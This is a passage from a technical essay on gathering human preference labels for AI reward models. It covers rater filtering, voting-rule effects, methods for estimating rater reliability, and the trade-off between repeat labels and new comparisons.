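If 60% of a population prefers A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If selection leaves a pool in which 90% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Selection produces this pool if people who prefer A are six times as likely as the others to enter it, which can happen when an agreement test excludes raters with minority views along with careless ones.

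The later stage of training can magnify the difference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal version of that stage, which multiplies the model's odds of producing A instead of B by e^(k × gap), where k is the strength of the training. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either response and k is 3, it ends up producing B about 23% of the time with the gap of 0.41, and about once in 730 responses with the gap of 2.20.

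Whether this is a fault depends on what the labels are meant to represent. Using a pool of pharmacists improves the data if A gives the correct dose and 40% of the public would have chosen the wrong one. But if A is one side of a political dispute, the same shift toward A nearly removes the other side from the model.

Filtering raters for consistency can change the labels, even though the filter ignores their opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to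 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. Even so, a collector who filters for consistency should check which way the labels move.

Their work also raises a more basic doubt, that a rater may have no view to represent. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ratings that vary this much do not represent the designers, a fact or a constituency, so even a representative panel needs a check that its members have a view on the question.

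### Mixed populations and the Borda count

Real datasets contain many responses, judged by many raters who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning on such data ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves the same for direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model does not avoid this.

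Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model gives higher rewards to responses with higher Borda counts. The average win rate it predicts for each response must equal that response's average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. Otherwise, raising or lowering the response's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

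*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward even though three of the five people like blue best.

Small changes to the pool or the procedure can reverse this result:

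- If one of the two people who like red best fails a screening test, blue wins by 6 to 5.
- If the collector takes a majority vote on each pair before training, blue also wins, because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Halpern and colleagues note that this step replaces the Borda count with another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts contests won.
- If the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 wins and blue stays at 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain from misreporting in this way, which matters most when raters know they are deciding a contested question.

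Even when the pool of raters is representative, comparisons record little about how much people care. Suppose half the raters slightly prefer B, with a reward gap of 1, and the other half strongly prefer A, with a gap of 10. About 63% of labels will favour A. If the second gap were 100, the share would still be about 63%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that even with just two differing raters, no algorithm can always recover their average reward from such data, however much of it there is. A collector who wants the model to reflect strong minority needs has to ask about them directly or give those raters more weight.

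### When different groups judge different topics

The Borda result assumes that every pair goes to the same mix of people, and assignment by quality deliberately breaks that assumption. In the colour example, suppose the people who like red best judge green against blue, the people who like blue best judge blue against red, and anyone can judge red against green. Then green beats blue, blue beats red and red beats green. Each colour wins one comparison, so all three get the same reward, even though all five people prefer red to green.

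The problem is smaller if one group judges every response to a given prompt. The rewards for that prompt then follow that group's preferences, which is what a collector wants when clinicians judge medical answers. But a reward model also applies what it learns on one topic to others. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like the detail. Their labels don't show whether jargon suits the topic or only suits experts, so a reward model trained on them may reward jargon in answers to people who cannot follow it. Statisticians call this confounding, because the rater's background affects both which responses they see and which they prefer.

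Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a similar effect in Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons record helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. The combined model was nearly as good as the helpfulness model at judging ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those could easily miss the problem. Raters were asked a different question for each dataset, but a reward model is equally unable to detect differences between groups of raters.

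The same researchers also trained a model that gives each response a range of possible scores. Judging responses by the low end of that range cut the 25% to 13%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary answers by two percentage points. This method can help when nobody recorded the source of the disagreement. A collector who controls assignment can do better by storing the rater's group and the question asked with every label.

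Those records are useful only if the groups' work overlaps. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that each group have some chance of judging each kind of comparison. PLLuM's rule for sensitive prompts did not meet this condition. If a reward model learned a cautious tone from those labels, nobody could tell from the data whether the prompts called for caution or the raters preferred it. Sending a small random sample of the milder sensitive prompts to both groups would have made it possible to compare the groups' judgments.

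## Measuring rater quality without an answer key

A collector can try to measure whether a rater read both responses even when nobody can say which is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this with one unknown for each rater, called commitment (η). It is the probability that the rater judges a comparison with care rather than picking a response at random. A rater with η = 0.8 picks at random on one comparison in five, on average. The model assumes that η is the same for every comparison, however long or dull. It also leaves out raters who read carefully but have trouble telling similar responses apart. A separate measure, rationality (β), describes that trouble.

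Nobody can observe η directly, so collectors check how often a rater's labels match labels from another source. That source can be an expert, the same rater on an earlier day, a gold question, or an estimate based on everyone's answers. The meaning of a low match rate depends heavily on which source the collector uses.

### Agreement with an expert

An expert judges a random sample of the comparisons a rater has already labelled, and the agreement score is the share on which they chose the same response. In Liu and colleagues' model, its expected value is:

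match rate = (1 + c̄η) / 2

Here c̄ is the average, over the sampled comparisons, of c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½), where p is the share of careful raters who prefer response A and pₑ is the probability that the expert prefers it. If careful raters and the expert are certain to choose the same response, c is 1. If either would choose each response half the time, c is 0, and the comparison provides no evidence about the rater's care. If careful raters and the expert would each choose A 75% of the time, c is 0.25. A fully committed rater then matches the expert 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses.

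With gaps this small, telling raters apart takes many checks. Let m₀ be the match rate of a rater at η = 0.8 and m₁ that of a rater at η = 1. If the collector accepts a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other, the number of checks per rater is about:

n = [1.645 × (√(m₀(1 − m₀)) + √(m₁(1 − m₁))) / (m₁ − m₀)]²

At c̄ = 0.2, the two match rates are 58% and 60%, and n is about 6,500 checks per rater. At c̄ = 0.5, the rates are 70% and 75%, and n falls to about 860. Anthropic's raters and researchers agreed about 63% of the time. If the raters were fully committed, that implies a c̄ of 0.26 and roughly 3,800 checks per rater.

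A rater who guesses on everything is much easier to detect, which takes about 265 checks at c̄ = 0.2 and 38 at c̄ = 0.5. PLLuM's 100 expert-labelled items could therefore probably catch these raters, but not those who guess on a fifth of their work.

Liu and colleagues also showed that, whatever test the collector uses, n checks per rater leave its two error rates adding up to at least ½e^(−nD), where D measures how distinguishable the labels of a more and a less committed rater are on an average comparison. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, bringing this limit down to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checks per rater. Skywork's dataset needed far fewer, because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. The preference probabilities used in these calculations were estimated from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from human scores for HelpSteer and from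 GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback.

The range of 100 to 500 checks is a best case, since the limit allows for a test that uses the true value of p on every comparison. If every comparison splits careful raters 75 to 25, the limit is about 250 checks for a combined error of 10%. Checking against an expert who always picks the more popular response takes about 860 checks, and checking against an expert who is just another careful person, choosing that response 75% of the time, takes about 4,100. Liu and colleagues point out that if a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, even a few hundred weekly checks are impractical. A company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

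A bigger problem is that the collector rarely knows c̄. A match rate of 60% fits both a fully committed rater with c̄ = 0.2 and a rater with c̄ = 0.5 who is careful only 40% of the time. The first rater may have different tastes from the expert. Unless raters are there only to apply the designers' judgement, different tastes and carelessness call for different responses, but the match rate doesn't separate them.

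### Self-consistency

To avoid comparing people with one another, Liu and colleagues propose showing some comparisons to the same rater twice. The collector slips n earlier comparisons back into the rater's work and counts how often the second label matches the first:

match rate = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The term δ represents honest wavering. A careful rater changes their answer on a second look with probability δ/2. At δ = 0.2, a fully committed rater therefore matches their earlier answers 90% of the time, and a rater at η = 0.8 matches theirs 82%. Telling these two raters apart takes about 200 repeated comparisons, while telling a committed rater from one who guesses on everything takes about 11.

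Repeating items takes the rater's time but requires no expert. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That gives 100 repeats per person, half the number needed for the harder distinction. They set a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify people who answer nearly at random but not enough for much else.

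The advantage over expert checks depends on δ being small, and *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes values for δ instead of measuring it. The main contract calculations use 0.02, and further ones go up to 0.20. Whether such values are realistic depends on why careful people split 75 to 25 on a comparison. If three quarters of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, each person will repeat their answer and δ is near zero. If instead everyone is unsure and picks A three times out of four, 1 − δ equals (2p − 1)², or 0.25. This is the same as c when the expert is an ordinary careful person, so self-consistency would need as many checks as expert agreement. A collector can find out which case applies by having a few people known to be careful, such as members of the research team, label the same pilot comparisons twice.

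Ghafouri and colleagues' work on PRISM suggests that wavering is common, at least when people give scores out of 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. The team then examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by that much even though the prompt, response and model were the same. In 25 of these, they judged that the content, such as a chatbot's greeting, gave no basis for a stable preference. In 14, people seemed to apply different standards at different times. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only four cases looked like misreading. These results don't give a value for δ, because choosing between two responses leaves less room for wavering than a 100-point scale, and the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. They do suggest leaving greetings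 and other trivial exchanges out of the repeats, since a rater who wavers on those may be careful elsewhere.

The formula also tacitly assumes that attention need only be counted once, although a rater answers a repeated comparison on two separate occasions. If attention lapses independently each time, the answers match dependably only when the rater is careful on both occasions, so η² replaces η. Lapses are then easier to detect, and about 70 repeats are enough instead of 200. A collector who used the original formula would underestimate commitment, estimating η as 0.8 when it is 0.89.

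How the collector orders the responses on the screen makes a large difference to one kind of careless rater, the person who always clicks on the left one:

- If the repeat shows the responses in the same order, this rater matches their earlier answer every time and looks like the most reliable person in the pool.
- If the repeat always swaps them, the rater contradicts their earlier answer every time. A match rate of 0% is far below the 50% of someone who guesses, so it identifies the habit as well as the carelessness.
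- If the order is random on each showing, the rater matches half the time and looks like any other guesser.

Swapping every repeat is therefore the most informative choice, but a careful rater's slight bias towards one side of the screen will then count as wavering and raise δ.

Other shortcuts pass a consistency check whatever order the responses appear in. A rater who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, and one who pastes every comparison into a chatbot may be too. A rater who reads carefully but has misunderstood the instructions will also be consistent, and can stay that way for months. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

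### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

Gold questions can catch some of these shortcuts, if the collector can find comparisons with answers that careful people agree on. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use an existing reward model to find them. The model estimates the probability p̂ that people will prefer response A. The collector then ranks all comparisons by certainty, 2 × |½ − p̂|, and takes the highest-ranked. The team recommends having experts filter these candidates and using between a few tens and about a hundred questions. If there are very few, raters may learn to recognise them.

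To test the idea, the team compared one reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched the labels more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about.

It takes relatively few clear questions to distinguish a rater at η = 0.8 from a fully committed one. If every careful rater gets the questions right, the match rate is (1 + η)/2, and a rater at η = 0.8 has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 in a row correctly. The number of questions needed rises quickly if they are less clear than they seem, reaching about 90 when careful raters miss 4% of them.

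Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were gold questions, and answering both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary comparisons on which the reward model was almost certain. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select. The team measured accuracy on the remaining seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

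| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary comparisons separated good raters from weaker ones better, as the team had predicted, but the evidence for this difference is weak. With only seven comparisons per person, the four-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of roughly five points, even if as many people failed as passed. In the version with instructions, one question also asked how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, and the added sentence told people to select the response that explained how. Someone who followed the main instruction to choose the safer response but missed the last sentence of the prompt would have failed despite judging the comparison correctly.

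Liu and colleagues say that gold questions should have answers that are certain and should also resemble the rest of the work, but these aims conflict. In the social media question, one response refuses and the other lists cruel suggestions, so a rater who only looks for refusals will pass without reading further. Such questions test attention, and a collector cannot assume that raters who pass them will do well at comparing two competent answers to a tax question.

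The answer key also reflects the views of the people who labelled the reward model's training data. If they mostly agreed with each other, the model may assign a high probability to one response in a comparison that a different group would find contested. This is the main reason to have people review the list, and the reviewers should come from more than one group.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

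The last approach requires several raters for each comparison, but no expert, repeats or gold questions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1979 Dawid–Skene method to preference data under the name Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

Each comparison has one of three true answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each rater has a table of nine probabilities that gives the chance of each label for each true answer. Take two invented raters:

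| True answer | Cautious rater's labels (A, tie, B) | Decisive rater's labels (A, tie, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 |
| Tie | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.475, 0.05, 0.475 |
| B is better | 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.70 |

Suppose the cautious rater chooses A and the decisive rater chooses B. If the three answers were equally likely beforehand, the method multiplies the two raters' matching entries, which gives 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 for A, 0.10 × 0.475 = 0.0475 for a tie and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for B. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 60%, 23% and 17%. A is well ahead despite the split vote because the cautious rater hardly ever picks the worse response.

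The method then updates the tables. This comparison counts as 0.60 of a case in which A was better and the decisive rater said B, 0.23 of a case in which the two were tied and the rater said B, and so on. Adding up these fractions over all of a rater's comparisons gives a new table, which is used to recalculate the probabilities for the answers. The two steps alternate until the numbers converge, possibly on a solution that is not the best one overall. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three table entries for correct labels, which is 0.60 for the cautious rater and 0.48 for the decisive one.

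RGPO trains on the most probable answer for each comparison and drops those it classifies as ties. It weights each remaining comparison by how strongly the reliable raters agreed. In the version that uses the scaling formula directly, an evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.5, more than half the weight of about 0.88 given to a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. The team also used 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so they treated labels in the same list position as coming from the same person. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three methods that learn directly from comparisons. The baselines used the same methods but counted every rater's vote equally.

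RGPO improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and training method, with a median gain of about 2.4 percentage points. On the harder benchmark Arena-Hard, it improved 10 of the 12 results and slightly lowered the other two. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. One model scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any of this training, 6.1% after ordinary training on HelpSteer2, and 26.1% with RGPO.

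Most of the improvement came from the estimated answers, not the weights. In a test on MultiPref, the corrected win rate was 35.6% for the baseline, 38.3% for the full method, 37.5% without the weights and 35.8% with the weights but without the estimated answers. It is less clear that the answers were better because they accounted for rater reliability. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it trained on about 1,750 fewer comparisons. Dropping the hardest cases might help on its own. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing the comparisons raters had said they were least confident about, and the win rate reached only 36.1%. That is some evidence that accounting for reliability helped, though a better check would have removed the same number of comparisons, chosen by how close the vote was.

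The scores need careful interpretation. In MultiPref they averaged 0.65, but some were below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that those mostly belonged to people with very few labels. Excluding everyone below 0.4 would therefore mainly exclude newcomers. The tables also don't account for difficulty, so someone who happened to receive many close comparisons will look less reliable than an equally good rater who received easy ones. This is a serious flaw if the system sends harder comparisons to its better raters.

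### When a low score means a minority view

Dawid–Skene assumes that each comparison has one true answer. Collectors make much the same assumption when they use agreement scores to exclude people. A large pool of fully committed raters might all agree on half of the comparisons but split 70% to 30% on each of the others, with the same people in the minority every time.

A member of the majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on all of the first half and on 70% of the contested second half, for an agreement score of 0.85. A member of the minority agrees on all of the first half and 30% of the second, for a score of 0.65. Dropping raters who score below 0.75 removes the whole minority and nobody else. The contested comparisons then look unanimous, and a reward model can keep improving its fit to unanimous labels by widening the reward gap indefinitely.

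Careless raters with popular opinions score higher than careful raters with unpopular ones. The table assumes that careful raters are always consistent and that each comparison has enough labels to establish the majority's answer.

| Rater | Agreement with others | Self-consistency | Accuracy against the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority views | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Careful, minority views | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
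| Majority views, guesses half the time | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guesses every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows roughly the accuracy that Dawid–Skene would estimate for each rater. A careful rater in the minority gets the same estimate as one who never reads the responses, and therefore a weight of zero in a weighted vote. Self-consistency ranks all four raters correctly. Gold questions would give the same scores as self-consistency, provided they all came from the half of the comparisons on which everyone agrees.

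Real pools are messier than this example, and few people are in the minority on every contested question. But the same problem can arise without bad faith or any design flaw beyond a reasonable-looking threshold. A collector can test for it by checking whether the raters just below the threshold disagree with the majority on the same comparisons, because careless raters' disagreements should be scattered.

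Some projects remove disputed comparisons instead of raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers preferences across text, images and other media, dropped 15% of its samples because its raters reached no consensus. This was easier to justify than usual because every comparison came with a written criterion that the raters only had to apply, so disagreement was more likely to mean that someone had made a mistake or that the criterion was unclear. For an open question such as "Which response is better?", the same rule would delete most of the contested comparisons and leave a dataset in which people seem to agree about nearly everything.

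Filtering by self-consistency avoids the error in the table, but it can still shift the labels, as it did with the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The meaning of that result depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues defined inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the team could not measure consistency from repeated ratings. Instead, three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the team kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, the team divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance in random sets of their ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as across all prompts.

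Raters who judge by theme do better on this measure. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 gets a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for instructions gets a higher ratio, despite perhaps reading more closely. Some of the raters the filter removed may therefore have been more discerning, not careless.

The team split the raters at the median consistency, then repeatedly drew panels of five for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating was above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, so keeping only those raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, which overstates the effect of the filter. Still, 11% is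 a large change for a step that many collectors would regard as routine cleaning.

Collectors have to measure raters' consistency directly because they cannot screen for it using people's backgrounds. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Inconsistency also varied more than four times as much between themes as between raters. One consistency score per person may therefore be too coarse, because the same rater can have settled views on violence and hardly any on financial advice.

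### Separating error from group disagreement

A collector who knows which groups matter can keep the Dawid–Skene approach but drop the assumption of a single true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each item has one true label for each group of raters. A rater gives their group's label with a probability that represents their competence, and otherwise picks a label according to their own habits, such as always choosing the first option. The model estimates the groups' labels and each rater's competence together. In the 70–30 example, it could score the careful minority as fully competent because they always agree with one another.

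Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often people answered at random. NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one answer for everyone. As disagreement between the groups grew, MACE, Dawid–Skene and the other single-answer methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them, though it was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority.

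The minority's labels were harder to estimate because there were fewer of them. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were too few. This is partly because raters were assigned at random. With a 10% minority and five random raters, 59% of items get no minority label. A system that assigns comparisons to raters can avoid this by sending each selected comparison to a fixed number of people from each group, which uses the budget better than adding more random labels.

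The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records raters' gender, age, race and education. They trained models to predict how each group's labels would be distributed on new items. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on the raw labels or on those from single-answer methods. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. The team read the offensiveness items and found disagreements that did not split by demographic group. For example, some people found an encouraging remark offensive because it contained a swear word, while others excused an unkind one as sarcasm.

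Demographic groups may be a poor guide to preference comparisons for the same reason. People who like short answers, or who object to being told to consult a doctor, need not share an age or gender. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they label instead, but did not test this. Raters who share a bad habit, such as always picking the longer response, could then form a group whose members all look fully competent. Repeated comparisons would not expose them, because their answers would be consistent. The collector would need gold questions in which the longer response is clearly worse.

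## Splitting the budget between new comparisons and repeat labels

Estimating raters' quality from their agreement with one another requires repeat labels, and every repeat uses money that could have bought a label on a new comparison. Crowdsourcing customers often accept that cost because they want the right answer for every item. If a shop wants to know which of 1,000 product listings are duplicates, each wrong label is an error in the final result. Someone collecting preferences instead wants a reward model that can score responses nobody has compared. A wrong label matters only if it makes those scores worse, and a label on a new prompt may improve them more than a second label on an old one.

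*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between competing language models. Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 contests on average, enough to estimate its score from its own record. In preference data, each response usually appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so a label on one comparison changes the predicted scores of many other responses.

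### When repeats are worth buying

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested repeat labels on 12 standard classification datasets. They replaced the true labels with simulated ones that were correct with probability p, then compared buying more labels for the same items with buying one label for each new item. On the mushroom dataset, repeat labels improved the trained classifier more when p was 0.6 and there were 100 initial items, but new items improved it more when p was 0.8 and there were 50 initial items.

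Repeat labels also did well when items were expensive to obtain. When obtaining an item cost three times as much as labelling it, five labels per item beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets at p = 0.6 and tied on the other.

In preference collection, the labels are usually the expensive part. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled comparison at about $1.30, while generating a conversation with two candidate responses cost at most two cents, including an AI judge's label. Reusing a comparison for a repeat label therefore saves little money. It also saves no reading, because each additional rater has to read the whole comparison, which in HelpSteer3-Preference averages about 2,600 characters of context and two responses of 1,700 characters each (Wang and colleagues). Repeats make more sense where prompts are scarce, as real questions from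 patients might be.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, argue for labelling each item once. Their algorithm trains a model on the raw labels and provisionally treats its predictions as correct. It then estimates each worker's accuracy from how often their labels match those predictions, and retrains the model, giving more weight to labels from the more accurate workers. In their theory, one label per item is the better use of a fixed number of labels if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

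One label per item was also best in their experiments with much worse workers, including a simulation with 50,000 images in which only about a fifth of the workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. The result held for real crowd labels on photographs too, but it depended on checking workers against the model. With a standard method that compares workers only with each other, going from one label per item to five improved the results in the same simulation.

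### What 3,000 labels buy

Suppose a collector can afford 3,000 labels, and each rater picks the better response 75% of the time. With three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons, the majority is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or 84%. With one label on each of 3,000 comparisons, only 75% of the labels are right, but the reward model learns from three times as many comparisons.

The 84% is an average of two cases. About 44% of the comparisons end in a 3–0 vote, which is right 96% of the time. The other 56% end 2–1, and that majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single label, so the collector has paid for two extra labels on these comparisons without gaining any confidence in the result.

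Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If a rater prefers the better response with probability p, three separate labels give 3/(p(1 − p)) of information about p, which is 16 at p = 0.75. The majority of three labels is right with probability q = 3p² − 2p³ and gives (6p(1 − p))²/(q(1 − q)), which is 9.6 at the same p. Keeping only the majority thus loses 40% of the information at p = 0.75 and leaves as much as 1.8 single labels would give.

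If the collector keeps all three votes, none of that information is lost, but it still concerns only 1,000 comparisons. The final layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. The survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues lists language models with between 768 and 12,288 such features, so a final layer with 3,000 weights is realistic. Each comparison constrains these weights only through the difference between its two responses' features, so 1,000 comparisons leave at least 2,000 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any prediction on the training data. When new responses differ in those directions, their scores depend on how the developer set up the training rather than on anyone's preferences. Repeat labels don't constrain any of those directions, but 3,000 different comparisons could constrain them all.

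The parameter count probably exaggerates the difference. Many features overlap, and developers often train the whole network, not just its last layer. With only 3,000 labels for 3,000 weights, the model can also fit every label, including the 750 wrong ones, unless the developer stops training early or penalises large weights.

At 75% accuracy, which is below the 82.5% threshold, the formula from Khetan and colleagues gives an upper limit on the model's error that is about 16% lower with three labels per item than with one. The actual error could be anywhere below that limit, so this doesn't show that repeat labels are better. In their experiments, single labels did better even at accuracies below 75%. On balance, spreading labels over more comparisons looks better, provided the collector has some way to find careless raters.

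Either plan may include too few comparisons to improve the model. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries. An AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 28% after 769 comparisons and 31% after 3,000. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the starting level.

### What a 2–1 vote records

Recording a 2–1 vote as a plain win also makes the reward model overconfident. If 75% of raters prefer a response, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two responses is ln 3, or 1.10. A majority of three raters favours that response 84% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 1.69.

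In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this overconfidence in reward models trained on MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison. On comparisons where no rater opposed the majority's choice, a model trained on combined labels gave its favoured response a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for a model trained on every label separately. The two models predicted individual raters' choices about equally well, at 66% and 65%. Keeping the split therefore mainly affects the size of the reward gaps, which matters because later training magnifies them. Sheng and colleagues found that keeping the split also improved accuracy in most of their datasets at p = 0.6, but not at 0.8.

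A cheaper way to learn about the size of a gap is to ask each rater how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) used a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and gave strong preferences up to three times the weight in training. This raised the reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%. However, the paper averaged the strengths over three raters, so a single rater's answer may be less useful.

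### Why some comparisons still need several raters

A collector who buys only one label per comparison can still check raters with gold questions, or against the reward model as Khetan and colleagues did. But the reward model is a weak check, because those that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref matched individual raters' choices only about 65% of the time. If a careful rater matches the model on 65% of the comparisons it wasn't trained on, telling that rater apart from someone who always guesses takes about 115 labels, and from someone who guesses a fifth of the time, about 2,800. Careful raters with unusual tastes will also look bad by this measure.

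Single labels also cannot show which comparisons are contested, and no check on raters can fix this. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the strongly contested ones. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more divisive than an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. Standard Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every rater's label. Models designed to predict a range of opinions about each response scored between 0.55 and 0.65. These models are still poor detectors, and training them requires comparisons with several labels each.

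A sensible compromise is to send a random subset of comparisons to several raters and the rest to one rater each. The collector has to choose how many raters see each shared comparison and how many shared comparisons each rater gets.

Four or five raters per shared comparison is a reasonable choice. If careful raters are evenly split, three of them will all agree by chance 25% of the time, four 12.5% and five about 6%. For a 70–30 split, the figures are 37%, 25% and 17%. One dissenting vote is still weak evidence that a comparison is contested, because if raters each make a mistake on one easy comparison in ten, a group of four will have at least one dissent on 34% of easy comparisons.

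The number of shared comparisons per rater depends on what the collector wants to detect. If careful raters agree with a colleague 75% of the time, it takes about 38 shared comparisons to distinguish one of them from a person who always guesses. With 20 raters who give 150 labels each, the 3,000 labels could be divided like this:

- Each rater judges 40 shared comparisons. At four raters per comparison, these 800 labels cover 200 comparisons.
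- Each rater judges 110 comparisons that nobody else sees, which covers another 2,200.

The reward model then learns from 2,400 different comparisons, a fifth fewer than with no repeats. The shared subset also gives an estimate of how much of the dataset is contested. If 39% of its 200 comparisons are disputed, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

This plan requires each rater to give many labels. With 75 raters giving 40 labels each, measuring everyone this way would use the whole budget, and gold questions would be better. Changing which raters share comparisons also helps, because raters who always share them with the same three people can be compared only with those three.

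The collector can buy further repeats after seeing the first labels. Sheng and colleagues got the best results by relabelling items whose answer was uncertain based on both the existing labels and the trained model's predictions. At p = 0.6, this gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, against 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. Their items had right answers, though. With preferences, the rule would use too many labels on contested comparisons, as would Khetan and Oh's 2016 algorithm.

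### What recent datasets do

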